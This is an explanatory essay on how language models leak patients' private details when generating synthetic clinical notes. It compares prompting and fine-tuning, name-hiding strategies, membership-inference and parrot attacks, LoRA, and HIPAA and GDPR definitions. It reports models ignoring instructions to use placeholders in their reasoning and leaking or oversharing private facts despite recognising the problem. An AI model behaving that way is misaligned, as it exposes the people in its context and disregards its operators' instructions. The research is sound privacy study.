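> Asthma; male. Colm Brady, 34, came to the Harrow Lane clinic on 2 April. He fits kitchens in Thorpe. We gave him a stronger inhaler because he wheezes at night.
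>
> Asthma; female.

Both examples begin with a full name, so the new note should too. The labels specify a woman but not her name. The model could make one up, but "Teresa Lindqvist" is the only woman's name in the prompt, so the model is likely to reuse it. When the model reaches the treatment, the label "asthma" makes words about inhalers more likely than words about HIV. The result could be a note about a Teresa Lindqvist with asthma, which repeats the name from the example without the HIV diagnosis.

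If the last line read "HIV; female", nothing would steer the model away from Teresa's diagnosis, and the same mechanisms could reproduce most of her note. This matters for the 2024 test because every label of a new note had to occur in at least one example. The model therefore had to write about a new combination of diagnoses that already appeared in the prompt. Following a single example would have been easier when its labels closely matched the new ones, but Ramesh and colleagues do not report leakage by degree of match.

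This account is an inference. The experiments on copying and binding used word lists, short sentences and made-up sequences, and no published study appears to have traced a privacy leak to these circuits. The account also predicts more copying than the 2024 test found. An induction head that has helped to produce "Lindqvist" should then favour "52" and "came to the Harrow Lane clinic", but the prompted model in that test seldom repeated the words next to an identifier. Competing continuations from several examples, the model's own style or the setting that discourages repetition may explain this.

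The labels also don't include Teresa's job or town, so those details could return with her name even when her diagnosis does not. The 2024 test may overstate how often names return, because its "names" were tags like `[**Hospital1 18**]`. A model can easily invent a woman's name, but it has probably seen few such tags outside the prompt, so the easiest way to produce one is to copy it.

### New names with old wording

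If labels decide what changes, a prompt that asks for new names but not for new medical content should have the opposite effect. Zhao and Field ran a similar experiment on notes from the same hospital. When they added lists of identifiers to prompts without labels, the share of leaked identifiers fell by about 60%, while the overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) fell by only about 20%. In the court cases, the lists removed nearly all the real identifiers but less than a third of the overlap.

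Together with the 2024 test, this suggests that a prompted model changes what the labels specify and tends to keep the rest. But the two studies used different models and measures. A better test would give one model the same notes with new diagnoses, new names or both, and count the identifiers and private facts that reappear in the output in each case.

The evidence on other features of the prompt is thin. Zhao and Field always used three examples and a temperature of 0.7, which they list as a limitation. They suggest that larger models copy less, but their results are mixed. Llama 3.1-8B had a lower ROUGE-L than the 1.3-billion-weight model when they blocked identifiers (0.33 against 0.36) and a slightly higher one when they did not (0.32 against 0.31). In the studies of tables, prompted models leaked less when they had more rows, but nobody has shown the same for copied context in clinical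 notes. The similarity of the examples should matter too, since ten notes about the same disease offer many versions of the same sentence, but neither study measured it.

Temperature probably affects long passages more than names. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of copying each word correctly. It then reproduces a two-word name in full 90% of the time and a 20-word sentence 36% of the time. If a higher temperature lowers the chance per word to 80%, these rates fall to 64% and about 1%. Real copying is less regular, because a model may become more confident as a copied passage gets longer. Still, random sampling alone could produce text that contains a name without the sentence it came from.

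### Summaries keep people and facts together

Unlike a synthetic note, which should differ from its examples, a summary should match its source. In *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026) studied software that turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Patients often mention other people during a consultation, and most of what they say about those people does not belong in the patient's medical record.

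The researchers began with ten consultations that experts had written or volunteers had acted out. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one so that the patient also talked about someone else, once for every combination of six relationships (such as a child, a friend or a colleague) and seven topics (such as mental health, political views or sex life). This gave 420 transcripts. None of the added information was relevant to the patient's care, so any of it that appeared in the note was a leak.

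Six models from late 2024 then wrote notes from the transcripts, with or without an instruction to include only information relevant to the patient's care. The table shows the results for prompts that did not prescribe a structure for the note. A leak counts as identified if the same sentence also contains a name or the person's relationship to the patient.

| Model | Any leak, no instruction | Any leak, with instruction | Identified leak, no instruction | Identified leak, with instruction |
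|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 36% | 22% | 28% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 26% | 8% | 18% | 4% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 28% | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 36% | 33% | 27% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 6% | 5% | 0% |

Without the instruction, about three-quarters of the leaking notes from the four open models (Llama and Mixtral) tied the information to an identified person, compared with about a third from the two Claude models. The true shares may be a little lower, because the software looked for any name in the sentence and could have counted the patient's own name. The leaks were most often about health and lifestyle, probably because these topics resemble what belongs in a clinical note.

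Across all the settings, the instruction cut identified leaks by 7.2 percentage points on average and leaks of any kind by about 10 points, but did not stop them, even though the models could usually recognise the problem. When Chim and colleagues asked whether a clinician may share such information through the patient's record, every model correctly answered no at least 83% of the time. One note named a colleague, Lisa, and mentioned her worries about her mental health in the same sentence that said they had been left out.

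Having the model edit its note in a second step worked better. When the researchers told it to keep only information relevant to the patient's care, leaks of any kind appeared in 2% to 6% of notes, although the notes also lost some relevant facts. When they used the vaguer instruction to "preserve privacy", 12% to 33% of notes still contained leaks, and the models often replaced "his mother" with "a family member" but kept the private fact.

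These results show that prompted models can reproduce a person's identity together with a private fact when the task rewards completeness. A clinic that asks a model to rewrite or condense Teresa's note is giving it a similar task, and should not assume that the output will contain only her name. The rates do not show how often in-context learning would expose Teresa, because the prompts contained no worked examples. The transcripts were also tidier than real conversations, and newer models may do better.

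### Private data in a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and details from the prompt can appear in this reasoning trace as well as in the answer. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented personal profiles with 26 details each, such as a name, an age and health conditions. The researchers described a task, such as booking a restaurant table, and asked for one of the details. The models had to decide whether sharing it was appropriate, and to use placeholders for private details in their reasoning.

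The models mostly did not follow the instruction about placeholders. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of the traces contained private data, and at most about 5% contained a placeholder. The researchers examined 100 of the leaking traces by hand and found that about 75% of the leaks repeated one detail, such as the user's age, and about 17% repeated several. Each question asked about a single detail, which made single-detail leaks more likely.

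When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of reasoning traces with private data rose by about 12 percentage points, while the answers became about 10 points safer. But on average, 5.55% of the answers contained some of the reasoning, and for one model 26.4% did. A clinic that uses such a model to write synthetic notes should delete the traces and check the notes for stray reasoning.

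Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, report higher rates, but for direct requests. They put 11 types of personal data into prompts and then asked for them, for example by telling the model to list any email addresses. Six models disclosed the data in 52.3% of cases when they answered normally and in 86.3% when the prompt demanded step-by-step reasoning. These are real failures, because the models were supposed not to repeat personal data, but a clinic asking for a new note does not ask for anyone's email address. The researchers counted only exact repetitions of each item, so their figures do not show whether the models also repeated other facts about the person.

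A model can also infer a private fact that no document states. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether models that draw on several sources combine harmless fragments into a sensitive conclusion. Four models revealed such a conclusion in 81.4% of their final answers with reasoning switched on and 89.4% with it off. In some cases the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning trace. If Teresa's name, job and treatment were in three separate documents, a model could connect them without copying a sentence from any document.

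### What a four-word window misses

Because the 2024 test matched only an entity and up to four nearby words, it would miss a paraphrase like this:

> Ms Lindqvist drives children to school. Her antiretrovirals made her dizzy, so the doctor switched them.

Anyone who knows what antiretrovirals are learns that Ms Lindqvist has HIV. But the words around her surname are "Teresa" and "52, came to" in the original, and "Ms" and "drives children to school" in the output, so no phrase that includes her surname matches. If the software lists her as "Teresa Lindqvist", it will not even count her name as leaked. The diagnosis appears in the sentence after her surname, where she is only "her".

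A longer window would not solve this, because a 20-word match fails as soon as one word changes. In *SynthTextEval*, Ramesh and colleagues plot copied entities in court cases against window length. This helps separate short stock phrases from long copied passages, but it still cannot detect a paraphrase.

Chim and colleagues searched by meaning instead. They turned each private topic into a question and used a model trained to match questions with answers to flag any sentence in the note that was close enough in meaning. An annotator agreed with 86 of 100 leaks the software flagged, and the researchers estimated that the software found 84% of all leaks. To measure the quality of the notes, they also had a model split notes into single facts and check whether another text supported each one. A clinic could use the same method to measure leakage by splitting Teresa's note into facts, such as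 "Lindqvist takes HIV medication", and counting how many of them each synthetic note supports. With ten examples in the prompt, the clinic would have to compare each new note with ten originals.

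## Whether a name without its record harms the person

Suppose the clinic treats only HIV and publishes its file as "synthetic notes from an HIV clinic". One note describes a Teresa Lindqvist, aged 31, who works in a bakery and has come for a flu vaccination. Only the name is real, so the 2024 test would count no copied context. Whether the note harms the real Teresa Lindqvist depends on what a reader can work out from her name and the file's title.

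### What the file's origin adds to a name

Every patient at this clinic has HIV, so a reader who believes the model took Teresa's name from a real patient's note will conclude that she has HIV, even though the synthetic note never mentions it.

*Evaluating the risk of sharing a de-identified text*, a guide from Norway's labour and welfare administration (NAV), distinguishes three kinds of disclosure, all of which can happen here. The reader may work out which living person the name refers to (identity disclosure), and so learn that her record was in the collection (membership disclosure) and that she has HIV (attribute disclosure). Each inference depends on the one before, and each can fail. There may be several Teresa Lindqvists, the model may have made the name up, or the real Teresa may be a nurse at the clinic rather than a patient.

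At a general hospital, the same name would reveal much less, because most people in Ashby have probably been patients there. Child-protection files fall in between. A name in them might belong to a child, an accused parent, a neighbour who reported a concern or the caseworker. A reader can't tell which from the name alone, but may well assume the worst. Some names need no protection. NAV gives the example of judges and lawyers, who appear in court rulings only because of their jobs.

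Names also differ in how well they identify someone. If 3,000 women in the country are called Sarah Jones, the name alone does not identify any of them. If six of them live in Ashby and only one of those is 52, her name, town and age together identify her. There may be only one Teresa Lindqvist, in which case her name is enough. Hirschman and Aberdeen (2010), in *Measuring Risk and Information Preservation*, proposed measuring such combinations for this reason. A room number reveals much more when it is combined with the name of the hospital. A plain count of returned entities, like the one in the 2024 test, does not measure these differences.

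The risk also depends on what else a reader can look up. *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* found that the chance of identifying people in US health data varied greatly with the population they came from. The differences grew once the researchers accounted for each state's policy on voter registration lists.

### Hiding real names among invented ones

The main argument that a bare name need not do harm is that a reader can't tell it from an invented one. Hospitals already use this idea, known as hiding in plain sight, when they share real notes. Software that removes identifiers usually misses a few. If it replaces the names it finds with "[NAME]", a "Teresa" it missed is obvious, but if it uses realistic invented names instead, the missed one looks like all the others.

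Hirschman and Aberdeen planned to measure how much this reduces the risk. In *Hiding in plain sight*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) then estimated that the method could raise effective protection above 99% without better detection, though they called for more rigorous tests. Stanford's medical school uses it, according to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*.

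A model that writes synthetic notes invents names, and these may hide the real ones without any extra step. If a file contains 1,000 equally plausible names and the model copied five of them from real patients, any one name, such as Teresa, has a 0.5% chance of belonging to a real patient. That is too low to justify believing anything about her.

The more often the model copies real names, the more often a reader who assumes a name is real will be right. In Zhao and Field's test of prompting without safeguards, half of the outputs contained a private identifier. If half the names in the clinic's file were real, the reader would be right half the time. Real names are therefore best hidden when the clinic has already blocked most of them.

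### Repeated names, rare names and lists of suspects

The calculation also assumes that a reader can't distinguish the real names from the invented ones, but repetition can make real names stand out. If the clinic reuses the same ten examples for thousands of notes, "Teresa Lindqvist" may appear forty times while most invented names appear once or twice. A frequent name isn't necessarily real, because a model may also repeat some invented names, but a reader could use frequency to decide which names to check first.

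In real notes with replaced names, the danger is the reverse. Most software uses one invented name for a patient throughout a note, so if it replaces Teresa's name with "Mary Olsen" nine times and misses the tenth mention, the name that differs is the real one. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) describes software that switches to a new invented name about half the time. In simulations where it missed one identifier in 1,000, this reduced the share of notes that leaked from 27.1% to 0.1%. That result assumes a real name is hidden as long as missed identifiers do not outnumber the repeats of the most common invented one.

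Rare names are harder to hide, especially from someone who already has a person in mind. NAV warns that attackers may have a list of people they suspect are in the data. An employer who searches the file for Teresa wants to know how likely it would be to contain her name if she had never been a patient, rather than which of 1,000 names is real.

The table shows a hypothetical case. The file contains 10,000 names, and the model makes up each name about as often as it occurs in the population. One person in 20,000 has the common name and one in ten million has the rare one. If a patient's note was among the examples, the model has an extra 5% chance of copying her name. Before searching, the employer thinks there is a 1% chance that she was a patient whose note the clinic used.

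| | Common name | Rare name |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the name appears if her note was not used | 39% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the name appears if her note was used | 42% | 5.1% |
| Employer's estimate after finding the name | 1.1% | 34% |

The employer learns almost nothing from finding the common name. If the employer finds the rare name instead, a faint suspicion rises to a probability of about one in three, even though the model copied no other detail.

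Detection software makes this problem worse because it tends to miss uncommon names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium. GPT-4o recognised 98% of popular American first names but only 57% of these names, and no system they tested averaged much above 80%. Pham and colleagues chose the names and sentences to be confusing, so the gap for ordinary rare names is probably smaller. Still, a clinic that builds its block list with such software will tend to block patients' common names and miss the rare ones.

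### Attempts to find the hidden names

In *Resilience of clinical text de-identified with "hiding in plain sight"*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2020) had four people search 200 real clinical notes for identifiers that the de-identification software had missed. On average, they found 26.8% of these identifiers, and 37.2% of their guesses were right. For patients' names, they found 23%, and 57% of their guesses were right. The two readers who worked at the institution that wrote the notes found 32% of the missed identifiers, compared with 22% for the two outsiders.

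About three-quarters of the missed patients' names therefore stayed hidden. But when a reader singled out a name, it was more likely than not to be real. An average chance of 0.5% across a whole file would do little to reassure the patients whose names stand out.

Software can find more. In *The machine giveth and the machine taketh away*, Carrell, Cronkite and colleagues (2019) tested what they call a parrot attack on 800 notes. The attacker marks everything that looks like an identifier in half of the notes, whether real or invented, trains a detector on those notes, and runs it on the other half. The detector probably misses the same kinds of identifier as the hospital's own software did, so any identifier it fails to mark may be real. The attack correctly picked out 211 of 310 missed identifiers (68%) and wrongly flagged 191 invented ones as real, so just over half of its guesses were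 right.

Neither attack carries over directly to synthetic notes, where the same model writes both the real names and the invented ones. But an attacker could adapt the idea if the clinic used a public model. The attacker could ask that model for thousands of similar notes, without giving it any private examples, and list the names it invents. Any name that appears in the clinic's file but not on that list would be worth checking, because it might be real.

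### A real name with an invented illness

A synthetic note can also harm someone by being wrong. It might say that Teresa Lindqvist has schizophrenia and has lost custody of her children, when only her name is real. An employer who finds the note may believe all of it. Lindqvist might find this harder to deal with than a true disclosure, because she would have to prove that something never happened, and the most convincing proof would be her real medical record.

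By the measures of leakage described so far, this note would count as a success, since the words around the name match nothing in the original. Hiding in plain sight protects Teresa only from readers who know that most of the file is invented. The software by Osborne and colleagues puts a notice at the top of each note that any match with a real person is unintentional, but the notice is lost if someone copies a single paragraph.

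In *Use of "Hidden in Plain Sight" de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data*, Farrow, Wilde and colleagues (2022) judged the risk of misidentification in Scottish health records to be minimal. This is reassuring about replacement names, which match a real person only by accident, but less so about names that a model copies from its prompt, because those belong to real patients. If the model attaches Teresa's name to a false diagnosis, a colleague who has seen her at the clinic will find it easier to believe.

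Attempts to protect privacy can create false claims. *Sanitization or Deception?* found that language models asked to hide private traits sometimes mislead the reader when they do so. For example, if a model changed Teresa's HIV medication to antidepressants but kept her name, it would hide her diagnosis but imply a false one. Removing her name would prevent both the disclosure and the false claim.

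### Names that would have appeared anyway

A common name can turn up even if the model has copied nothing, as the 39% in the table shows. To find out whether a particular record caused a match, the clinic needs a baseline. It can generate one batch of notes with Teresa's record in the prompt and another of the same size with a different patient's record in its place. If "Teresa Lindqvist" appears 40 times in the first batch and never in the second, the model almost certainly copied it. If "Sarah Jones" appears 12 times with her record and 11 times without it, there is no sign of copying.

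Doing this for every patient would take a lot of computation. A test that takes less is to leave some patients' notes out of the prompts and count how many of their names appear in the output anyway. If 4% of the names in the prompts appear in the output and 3% of the left-out names do, copying accounts for only about one percentage point, provided that the two groups have similar names.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, show how misleading a test without such controls can be. They tested whether three multilingual models had memorised email addresses and phone numbers from the public web text they were originally trained on. The usual tests give a model the words that came before the address, or just the owner's name, and count how often it produces the right answer. But a model given the name "Teresa Lindqvist" can easily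 guess teresa.lindqvist@gmail.com, even if it has never seen the address.

To measure these clues, Luo and colleagues found the longest run of characters that the answer shares with the prompt and divided its length by the answer's length. If the answer is the phone number 555 0143 and the prompt contains the fax number 555 0142, the first six of the seven digits match, so the overlap is 0.86.

Given the preceding text, the largest model recovered 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In the successful cases, the average overlap was 0.90 for email addresses and 0.85 for phone numbers, compared with 0.50 and 0.18 in the failures. For prompts with few clues, the success rate fell almost to zero in all 32 languages. When the prompt gave only the owner's name, about 80% of the addresses the models recovered were Gmail addresses, usually built from that name. With strong clues,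 the models could also produce the details of people who were not in the training data.

Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or in-context learning, and their models are small by current standards. Their objection also applies differently to a clinic's prompt. That prompt contains the private record, so copying from it is the leak and not a flaw in the test. But the clinic could count one leak as two if the model copies Teresa's name and then builds an email address from it. The address may be correct even if her note never contained one, and it could still help a stranger contact her.

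### People who can be recognised without a name

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that removing names and other identifiers leaves most of the risk in place, whereas the discussion so far has treated the name as the main danger. The paper considers an attacker who knows a few things about a person, perhaps from social media, and wants to find that person's record in a published file. For example, the attacker might know that Teresa drives a school bus, has had dizzy spells and recently changed her medication.

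The researchers split each original record into single facts, chose three at random and reworded them. Search software then looked for the published record that best matched the three facts in meaning. A language model compared that record with the original, fact by fact, to measure how much an attacker could learn.

The medical texts were patient descriptions from US licensing exams. After Microsoft's commercial Azure software removed the identifiers, an attacker with three facts could still learn 74% of the information. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 on private records and had it write new ones. Without differential privacy, the attacker could recover 48% of the information, even though no synthetic record corresponded to a single original.

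These figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary patient. Exam questions pack many clinical details into a paragraph, and facts chosen at random may include a test result that no neighbour would know. The 48% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because two unrelated patients with chest pain will share many facts. Xin and colleagues did not test in-context learning, but Zhao and Field found that prompting kept more of the original wording than fine-tuning did, so there is little reason to expect prompted notes to be safer from this attack.

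Invented names do little to stop a reader with enough general knowledge from identifying someone. Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3 read short descriptions of 20 celebrities with their identifiers replaced by invented ones. It recognised none of them at first, but identified 69% after the researchers changed the instructions. Celebrities are an extreme case, but a school bus driver is also well known in a town the size of Ashby.

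Differential privacy gave the strongest protection in the tests by Xin and colleagues, but it made the synthetic descriptions much less useful. On the exam questions, a model did worse with these descriptions than with none.

### What the law counts as identifying

US and European law treat these cases differently. Under HIPAA, the US law on health privacy, an organisation can share records as de-identified if it removes a fixed list of details, a method called Safe Harbor. *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record* (Meystre, Friedlin and colleagues, 2010) puts the number of items at 18. They include names, most dates, places smaller than a state, phone numbers, social security numbers and ages of 90 or over. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk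 of identification is very small.

In Teresa's note, Safe Harbor would require the clinic to remove her name, Harrow Lane, Ashby and 14 March. Her age, her job and her HIV medication could normally stay. The list treats the names Sarah Jones and Teresa Lindqvist alike. But where a name comes from matters. According to guidance from the US health department, a name alone, as in a phone book, is not protected health information, but it becomes protected when it appears with an indication that the person was treated at a certain clinic. The title of the clinic's file could supply that indication.

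The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such list and covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A description of an unnamed 52-year-old bus driver on HIV medication could therefore count as personal data if a neighbour could easily recognise her from it. The GDPR also gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, so it could cover a false diagnosis attached to a real and identifiable Teresa.

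In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a wider package. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' costs. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. A distant university might then be free to treat the bus driver's note as anonymous, even though her neighbours could recognise her.

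The member states did not accept this change. Their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. It also added wording on pseudonymisation, replacing identifiers in a way that someone with extra information can reverse. The Council still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission.

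## What a fair comparison with fine-tuning must hold equal

The studies that rank prompting and fine-tuning disagree partly because they count different things. When Zhao and Field gave their models lists of identifiers, 0.36% of private entities leaked from prompting and 0.35% from fine-tuning. These percentages have different denominators, so their similarity doesn't show that the two methods leak equally.

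### A percentage of what?

The prompting figure is the average share of one prompt's entities that appear in one output, while the fine-tuning figure is the share of the whole training set's entities that appear anywhere in the synthetic text.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes with five different entities each, and generates 1,000 synthetic notes. If fine-tuning leaks 0.35% of the 5,000 entities, that is about 18. With prompting, each synthetic note draws on three real ones, so each real note appears in three prompts on average, and its entities have three chances to leak. At 0.36% per chance, about 1.1% of the entities leak, or 54. The similar leak rates could therefore mean that prompting exposed three times as many entities.

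The other measure, the share of outputs with at least one private entity, is biased the opposite way. A prompted output counts as a leak only if it contains an entity from its own three documents, while a fine-tuned output counts if it contains one from any training document, which makes a chance match much more likely. A fair test would search both sets of outputs for the same people's details and subtract the matches with people whose records neither model received.

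### One prompt used many times

A clinic that needs thousands of notes will probably use each private example more than once. If an entity has a chance p of leaking in one run, and the runs are independent, its chance of leaking at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to Zhao and Field's rates for the court cases.

| Prompting method | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
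| Small model, with lists | 0.36% | 3.5% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, with lists and blocking | 0.82% | 7.9% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, with lists | 2.50% | 22% | 92% |
| Small model, no safeguards | 30.89% | 98% | almost 100% |

These are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, because the formula assumes that every entity is equally likely to leak. If 2% of entities accounted for all the leakage in the first row, each would leak in 18% of runs. After 100 runs, nearly all of them would have leaked, but they would still be only 2% of all entities. Zhao and Field do not report which entities leaked, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

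Reuse also changes how many people are at risk. Suppose the clinic has 40,000 patients with one note each and generates 10,000 synthetic notes, using three examples at a time. If it always uses the same three, only those patients are at risk, but with a 0.36% chance per run, each of their names is almost certain to appear. If it picks three at random each time, about 21,000 patients' notes enter a prompt and about 108 names leak. Reuse therefore leaks fewer names in total but puts each person in a prompt at much higher risk. With only three patients, the clinic could also ask for their consent.

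Fine-tuned models, too, leak more as they generate more output, as Ward and colleagues found with synthetic tables. A study that generates 1,000 notes by one method and 10,000 by the other therefore partly measures the difference in volume.

### What the attacker can see

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that detects whether a record was in the fine-tuning data, with an AUC of 0.942 on a medical dataset. The attacker can query the model and see each token's probability. They put a similar text in the prompt before the target record and measure how much this raises the record's probability. A record that the model trained on gains little, because the model has already learned most of what it can from that record.

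In the tests on tables, where the attacker saw only published rows, most fine-tuned language models had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.59. The data and models differ as well, but access probably explains much of the gap. Comparing Lu and colleagues' result with the 0.63 that Ward and colleagues found for a prompted Llama model would be meaningless, because one attacker could question a live model and the other had only a file. The comparison would make fine-tuning look much riskier than prompting.

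### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights or only a few. The most popular method that trains only a few is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each grid W as it is and trains two thin grids, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then uses W + AB in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, A might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and B 16 rows and 4,096 columns, where 16 is called the rank. Together, A and B hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

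Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, measured how much this choice matters. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of news text and tried to distinguish those passages from 10,000 others. Their attack compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, using only the words the fine-tuned model fails to predict, because training has the most room to raise probabilities there.

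Suppose Teresa Lindqvist's note says that she drives the school bus in Ashby, but the model predicts "London". If her note was in the training data, training will usually have made "Ashby" more probable, even if "London" is still the model's top prediction. The attack adds up all such increases across the note, on a logarithmic scale, and divides the total by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the model trained on the note.

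The table shows the share of training passages that the attack detected.

| Model | Full fine-tuning, false-positive rate 1% | LoRA, false-positive rate 1% | Full fine-tuning, false-positive rate 0.1% | LoRA, false-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

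With the smallest model, the attack detected 55 times as many passages after full fine-tuning as after LoRA, where it did little better than guessing. With Llama-2, it detected about six times as many.

Some of the difference may arise because the LoRA models learned less. Ilić and colleagues do not report how well either version predicted new articles, and *SOFT* (2025) notes that LoRA generally needs more passes through the data. When *SOFT* corrected for this by training both versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights to the same performance, LoRA still leaked less, although higher ranks leaked more. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, also found that LoRA greatly reduced memorisation while the models still did well on their tasks. LoRA therefore probably does reduce leakage, but a factor of 55 is unlikely to be typical.

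LoRA does not make training data safe either. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen attacks on LoRA models, assuming that the attacker had all the weights. After three passes through the data, the best attack on Llama-2 had an AUC of 0.765 on news stories, 0.721 on chatbot conversations and 0.775 on medical exam questions. After ten passes, when the models had begun to predict new text less well, the best AUC approached 1. Applying LoRA to only one type of layer reduced the best AUC on news stories from 0.765 to 0.585, with only a small loss of performance.

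The size of the training set also affects leakage. In another test by Ilić and colleagues, the AUC against a LoRA model fell from 0.87 with 10,000 training passages to 0.72 with 250,000. This supports the argument that each record is harder to detect when more records share influence over the model.

Changing fewer weights does not reduce every kind of leak. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) studies how fine-tuning can bring back private data a model already contained. For one version of GPT-2, LoRA, which changes fewer weights, recovered more of these secrets on average than full fine-tuning, with scores of 69.3 and 58.3. For two smaller versions, full fine-tuning recovered slightly more.

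Neither study in the earlier dispute used full fine-tuning. Given these results, it would probably have leaked more in both, which would have narrowed the gap that Duan and colleagues found and made prompting look better in Zhao and Field's results.

### Changing the records before training

The clinic can also change the records before training on them. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the earlier test with made-up medicines, compared six ways of fine-tuning on the same 5,000 artificial patient records. They split their 100 canary patients into five groups of 20 and included each patient's record 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times in the training data, depending on the group. This repetition is realistic because a hospital may have dozens of notes about one patient.

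They tested whether each model had memorised a canary's medicine both by giving it the record up to the medicine's name and by asking which medicine the patient took. In each test, they measured how improbable the right answer was under the model's predictions. They measured usefulness by how well the model predicted new records.

| Treatment | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Nothing | Most useful, but leaked heavily |
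| Removing identifiers | Software replaces names, addresses and similar details with placeholders | Helped little |
| Goldfish | Training skips about a quarter of the tokens | Useful, but leaked heavily |
| DP-SGD at ε = 8 | Training limits each record's influence and adds noise | Leaked little, but less useful |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewords each record and keeps the medical facts | In between on both |
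| Replacing distinctive details | A model also swaps rare details for plausible invented ones | Best balance |

With direct fine-tuning, leakage generally rose with the number of copies. It stayed low even at 64 copies with DP-SGD and with the last treatment when GPT-5.5 was the rewriter. DP-SGD did better than its guarantee requires, since ε = 8 applies to a single copy and gives practically no protection for 64. The rewriter handled each copy separately, so it may have replaced the same medicine with a different one each time, leaving the fine-tuned model nothing consistent to memorise.

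The last two treatments combine prompting with fine-tuning, because every private record goes into a prompt once before training starts. If the rewriter is a commercial model such as GPT-5.5, the clinic must also send its records to another company. Zhao and colleagues did not use private records as examples for writing new ones, so their results don't show where in-context learning would rank. They also used LoRA throughout, and full fine-tuning might have leaked more.

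In one study, GPT-5.6 compared the rewritten records with the originals. Its privacy scores closely matched the measured leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but its quality scores tended to be higher for records that produced less useful models (a correlation of −0.64). The quality result is a problem for anyone who wants to compare methods at equal usefulness. A clinic could therefore use a model to screen for leaks, but it would have to train something on the notes to find out how useful they are.

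### Leaking old records and oversharing new ones

The "privacy collapse" that Goel and colleagues found is a different harm. Their fine-tuned models overshared details in their context, such as the contents of a user's emails, but did not reveal the training data.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can have this effect. On the test of 493 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 24% after fine-tuning on empathetic conversations, 17% after customer-support chats and 20% after code that prints its internal variables for debugging. It fell by less than 2% after school maths problems. Goel and colleagues also ran a standard safety test on the models fine-tuned on the conversations and support chats. Scores changed by at most 2%, so a developer who ran only that test would miss the problem.

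Putting examples of an overly proactive assistant in the prompt caused no significant drop, but this comparison was also unequal, because the prompts held at most 256 examples and each fine-tuned model had learned from 3,000. Personal accounts of feelings with sympathetic replies tended to do the most damage, while detached exchanges did the least. Transcripts of therapy sessions might therefore be riskier to train on than a surgeon's notes, though Goel and colleagues did not test clinical notes.

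### Why larger models look both safer and riskier

Duan and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 exposed the examples in its prompt more than GPT-2-XL did, which has about 13 times as many weights. In the tests on tables, however, the 70-billion-weight Llama model had the highest average leakage of the prompted models. Zhao and Field's larger model leaked 2.50% of the entities in its prompt, compared with 0.36% for their small one, although the larger model may have already learned some of these public judgments in training.

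Larger models also tended to leak more after LoRA, both in the table above and in tests by Ran and colleagues. In those tests, the best AUC on news stories was 0.63 for GPT-2-XL and 0.77 for Llama-2. But Wang and Li found that model size did not have its usual effect on memorisation under LoRA. Among the models that rewrote patient records, larger and newer ones were generally better at removing distinctive details.

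The findings may conflict partly because the researchers treated usefulness differently. Duan and colleagues compared the two GPT-2 models at the same accuracy by choosing prompts for the larger model that matched the smaller one's best. They suggest that a larger model generalises better and so treats the examples in its prompt more like any other text. Ward and colleagues did not match usefulness, and the models that leaked more usually produced better data. Their comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of size, since the three models came from different makers and the small TabPFN-v2 leaked badly in its worst runs.

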